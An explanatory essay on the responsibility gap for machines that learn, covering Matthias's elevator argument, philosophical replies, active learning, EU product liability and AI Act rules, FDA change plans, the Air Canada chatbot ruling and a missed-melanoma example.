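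A person can't use ignorance as an excuse for harm if the ignorance is his own fault. Perhaps he threw away the instruction booklet, overlooked a warning sign or never asked a colleague to show him around. So he can be to blame for harm because he failed to ask a question.

Philosophers disagree about how much John must have been able to foresee. Some think he must have believed that Mary in particular might break her arm, while others think it is enough if he believed that somebody might get hurt. Most discuss what he could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not he actually did. By the looser standard, Microsoft's staff had no excuse, because they could have predicted that people on Twitter would try to teach Tay insults, even if they could not have predicted its exact words.

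A much stricter view would excuse nearly everyone. It holds that John is to blame for his ignorance only if he knew he was doing wrong when he threw away the booklet. If he didn't know, we have to look for an earlier moment when he knowingly did wrong, and often there isn't one. An engineer who never thought about abuse would then be blameless, and so would many careless drivers and doctors. The strict view is therefore a challenge to blame in general, not a special problem about machines.

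### Matthias's argument

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame even when everyone has been careful. With an ordinary machine, he says, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator by describing in a manual what the machine will do. For everyday objects, common expectations serve as an unwritten manual. If someone burns down his house with a normal candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

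A machine that goes on learning after its sale soon stops behaving as its manual describes. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will approach the shortest possible average wait, but could not have predicted this delay. The operator gave no command that caused it.

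His argument might be set out like this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she could control it and knew the relevant facts.
2. A machine that learns in use acts partly on what it has picked up from its surroundings, which its makers can neither predict nor control.
3. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so it will sometimes make mistakes.
4. People often can't supervise it, because it works too fast or knows things they don't.
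5. So it will sometimes cause harm for which nobody is responsible.

Matthias calls these cases the responsibility gap. He thinks society can't realistically do without such machines, because simpler programs can't handle the same tasks. He also thinks it would be unjust to blame people for what they could not control.

Another of Matthias's examples fits the argument less well. A program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images has learned from examples, and its designers have set it to raise a false alarm rather than miss a tumor. Matthias thinks the programmer isn't responsible for a false alarm, since he did the best he could. But the programmer knew what kind of mistake to expect and chose it over a worse one. He had both control and knowledge, so someone did make the choice in this case, and it was justified.

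The elevator is the better case, and whether its manufacturer is responsible depends on what the manufacturer needed to know. Matthias argues that statistical knowledge doesn't help to assign responsibility because it can't guarantee against errors, even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance. His critics reply that people are often responsible for risks without knowing when the harm will come.

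### Releasing the system as a choice

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) compares the user of a learning machine to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver has no control of the car at that moment, but he is still responsible because he knew he might have a seizure and chose to drive. In the same way, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon doesn't know which mistakes it will make, but she knows, or ought to know, that it may kill civilians.

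On this reply, a person can be responsible for a harm without having control at the moment it happens. Responsibility still requires knowledge, so a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without a proper warning, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the delay.

The driver is blameworthy because the risk he knowingly took was unreasonable. If his doctor had told him that his medicine made a seizure no more likely than a heart attack in any other driver, most people would call the crash an accident, even though he knew there was some risk. Likewise, a company that tests a learning system thoroughly, warns its customers and watches for trouble may have taken a reasonable risk, and if harm follows anyway, perhaps nobody deserves blame.

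Simpson and Müller accept this result, according to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took proper care, and people tolerate that if engineers have made the risk as low as they can and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps of this kind are acceptable, but they object that engineers have standards of reasonable care for bridges, while lawyers are still arguing about what such standards should be for AI. They also don't want engineers alone to decide how safe is safe enough, since experts may honestly believe they did everything that could be expected of them when the public would disagree.

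Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the idea of a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarizes the central argument as follows: if we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a suitable target for blame either, there is nobody we ought to blame, so there is still no gap.

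Whether the second half succeeds depends on how we define a gap. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) defines it as a mismatch between the responsibility that the leading theories can assign and the responsibility that strong intuitions demand. By that definition, a gap exists whenever people feel strongly that somebody must answer and none of those theories can assign responsibility to anyone. Tigard's argument would show that the feeling is mistaken, which is a way of living with the gap.

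*Find the Gap* offers another reason to doubt that machines have created a new problem. People routinely act with incomplete knowledge and control, and if this removed all responsibility, we could hardly hold anyone responsible for anything. A parent can't predict what a teenager will do at a party, but may still have to answer for leaving the car keys on the table.

### Several gaps under one name

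Part of the disagreement comes from the word "responsible", which people use for different things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci separate four:

- **Culpability**, or deserving blame. There is a gap if a self-driving car causes a crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- **Moral accountability**, the duty to explain one's reasons to others. There is a gap if a doctor can't tell a patient why she reached a diagnosis, because a program suggested it.
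- **Public accountability**, the same duty for public officials. There is a gap if a government relies on a private company's software that citizens can't examine.
- **Active responsibility**, the duty to prevent harm and promote good ends beforehand. There is a gap if engineers don't realize they have this duty, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfill it.

Learning makes the first gap more likely, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that the gap existed long before machines could learn, since large organizations can also cause harm for which no single member deserves blame. They think a manager who puts a car on the road, knowing that nobody can predict its behavior well enough, can be culpable for what it does. They are less sure about the developers, who have less say in the decision.

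People can also mistake responsibility shared among many for a gap in responsibility. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, a crewman had left the doors open while he slept, somebody else had failed to check them, and the designers had given the captain no warning lights. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the disaster to show that responsibility can be very hard to divide among many people even when none of it is missing. Tay's case is more like the ferry's than the elevator's. The users who taught it slurs are to blame for doing so, and that doesn't reduce Microsoft's blame for failing to expect them.

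Danaher mentions a European Commission report that adds a gap in compensation, where nobody has to pay the victim. This gap is the easiest to close, because a legislature can decide who pays. Closing it leaves the others open, since an insurer can pay for a crash without anyone explaining it or learning how to prevent the next one.

### When the system chooses its own data

Whether a system that asks its own questions widens the gap in culpability depends mostly on when it asks them.

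Developers who train a program on a fixed collection of photographs can examine the collection first, but in active learning the collection isn't complete until training ends. The two copies that searched for red doses ended up with different blind spots, and their designers could not have predicted from the rule alone which copy would have which.

But the designers could have found copy A's error before anyone relied on the results, because a hundred random tests would almost certainly have exposed it. The program can also keep a list of every dose it asked about, which shows the doses it never asked about. A learner's questions are often easier to examine than the reasons for its answers. Designers who skip such tests are like John when he failed to ask a colleague about the button.

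The argument for a wider gap is stronger when the system keeps choosing questions after its release, since those questions may be experiments on the world. A program that manages a patient's medicine might lower the dose to see what happens, and that experiment could harm the patient. No test before release covers everything such a program may try, and if it learns from its experiments, what it tries next will depend on their results.

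Even so, asking can give people back some of the control that learning takes away. Suppose the elevator system had to ask the building's manager before it left any floor without service for more than ten minutes. She would know about the executive on the 34th floor in time to help him. This works only if she can judge the request. A manager who must approve 300 requests a day will soon approve them all without reading them, and the company could then blame her for decisions she never really made.

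So a system that chooses its data widens the gap if its choices take effect before anyone can check them. If people can inspect the choices first, the gap need not widen and may narrow.

### Who pays in Europe

Courts can compensate a victim without settling the philosophical question. Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, software counts as a product, and a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect in its product even if the manufacturer was not at fault. The victim must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

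Article 7 defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, the effect of any ability to keep learning after the product reaches the market. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the directive, adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm this behavior causes. Matthias's second premise therefore offers the manufacturer little protection. Greater unpredictability may make it easier to argue that the product was never as safe as people were entitled to expect.

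Several other rules also make it harder for a manufacturer to avoid liability. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. Article 11 removes this defense if the defect comes from software still under the manufacturer's control, and the recitals mention machine learning among the examples. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, although the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from that party. A company in Microsoft's position could not reduce a victim's compensation by blaming the people who had corrupted its product. Article 10 helps victims who would find it excessively difficult to prove their case because the technology is complex. If a defect or its link to the harm is at least likely, the court must presume it unless the manufacturer rebuts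 the presumption.

One defense does resemble Matthias's argument. A manufacturer isn't liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time made it impossible to discover the defect. The standard is what anybody could have known, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. Member states may exclude the defense under certain conditions.

The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. An older learning system could still come under the directive, because a recital treats a product that has changed substantially through continuous learning as newly marketed from the time of the change.

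The directive covers only some kinds of harm, including death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim didn't use for work. Someone whom Tay merely insulted would get no compensation, and neither would the executive who missed his meeting.

### Rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act is designed to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs.

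Suppose a bank's program wrongly predicts that people from one district won't repay their loans. It rejects all their applications, so there is no repayment data to correct the error, just as nothing corrected copy A's error about the high doses. The bank could get the missing data by granting a few loans in the district at random and tracking repayment.

The duty was to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as judging whether someone should get credit, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI in certain regulated products.

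American rules for medical devices address the unpredictability more directly. A company normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a device, which would make continuous learning impractical. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes together with the device. In guidance from December 2024, the agency recommends that a plan for AI software describe the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and their risks and benefits. For example, a company might plan to retrain its skin program on pictures from new cameras and install the new version only if it still detects at least 95% of melanomas in a fixed test set.

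The company may then make those changes without further review, as long as it follows the plan. The AI Act has a similar rule for changes a developer specifies in advance. Both rules limit how a system may change, even though nobody knows beforehand exactly what it will learn. If a harmful change falls outside the plan, it is also clear who broke the rules.

### The airline's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case from 2024, the airline tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot said. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days after buying his ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, didn't allow applications after the trip, and Air Canada refused to pay.

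Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said to Moffatt. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the claim a "remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

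The ruling doesn't bind other courts. It also didn't test Matthias's argument about learning, because the airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. The case does show how hard it is to blame the machine. A chatbot has no money and can't feel a penalty, so a victim who could claim only against the chatbot would have no useful claim.

### One missed melanoma

Suppose that a program for examining moles tells a woman in the EU that a melanoma on the sole of her foot is harmless. She gets treatment months too late. The company put the program on the market after December 9, 2026. It could have come to make this mistake in three ways:

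| How the program learned | Why it missed the melanoma | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed training | The developers' collection contained almost no pictures of feet | The developers, by checking the collection or testing the program |
| Active learning before release | The program was wrongly confident about feet and never asked for those labels | The developers, by changing the rule for asking or testing the program |
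| Learning from users after release | Doctors at several clinics repeatedly marked such melanomas as harmless | The developers, by checking the corrections, and the doctors, by making fewer mistakes |

With fixed training, the developers controlled both the data and the finished program. With active learning, they gave up control of the individual examples but could still test the program before selling it. The program became dangerous after it had left their control only in the last case, and even then they had decided to let it accept unchecked corrections.

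The directive makes the manufacturer liable in all three cases if the court finds the program defective. In the first two, the manufacturer would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the problem, since a test on pictures of feet would have revealed it. In the third, the program may have been safe when it was sold. But if the manufacturer still controlled the learning, it can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose later, and the doctors' mistakes don't reduce what it owes the woman. She might also have a claim against her own clinic under national law if its doctors were careless.

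These rules give no special treatment to a program that chose its own training data. The directive's clause on learning and Article 15(4) of the AI Act both apply to what a system learns after it reaches the market, so neither covers an active learner that stopped learning before then. This distinction is sensible because a developer can test a finished program however it learned, but can't test in advance what a program will learn from its users.
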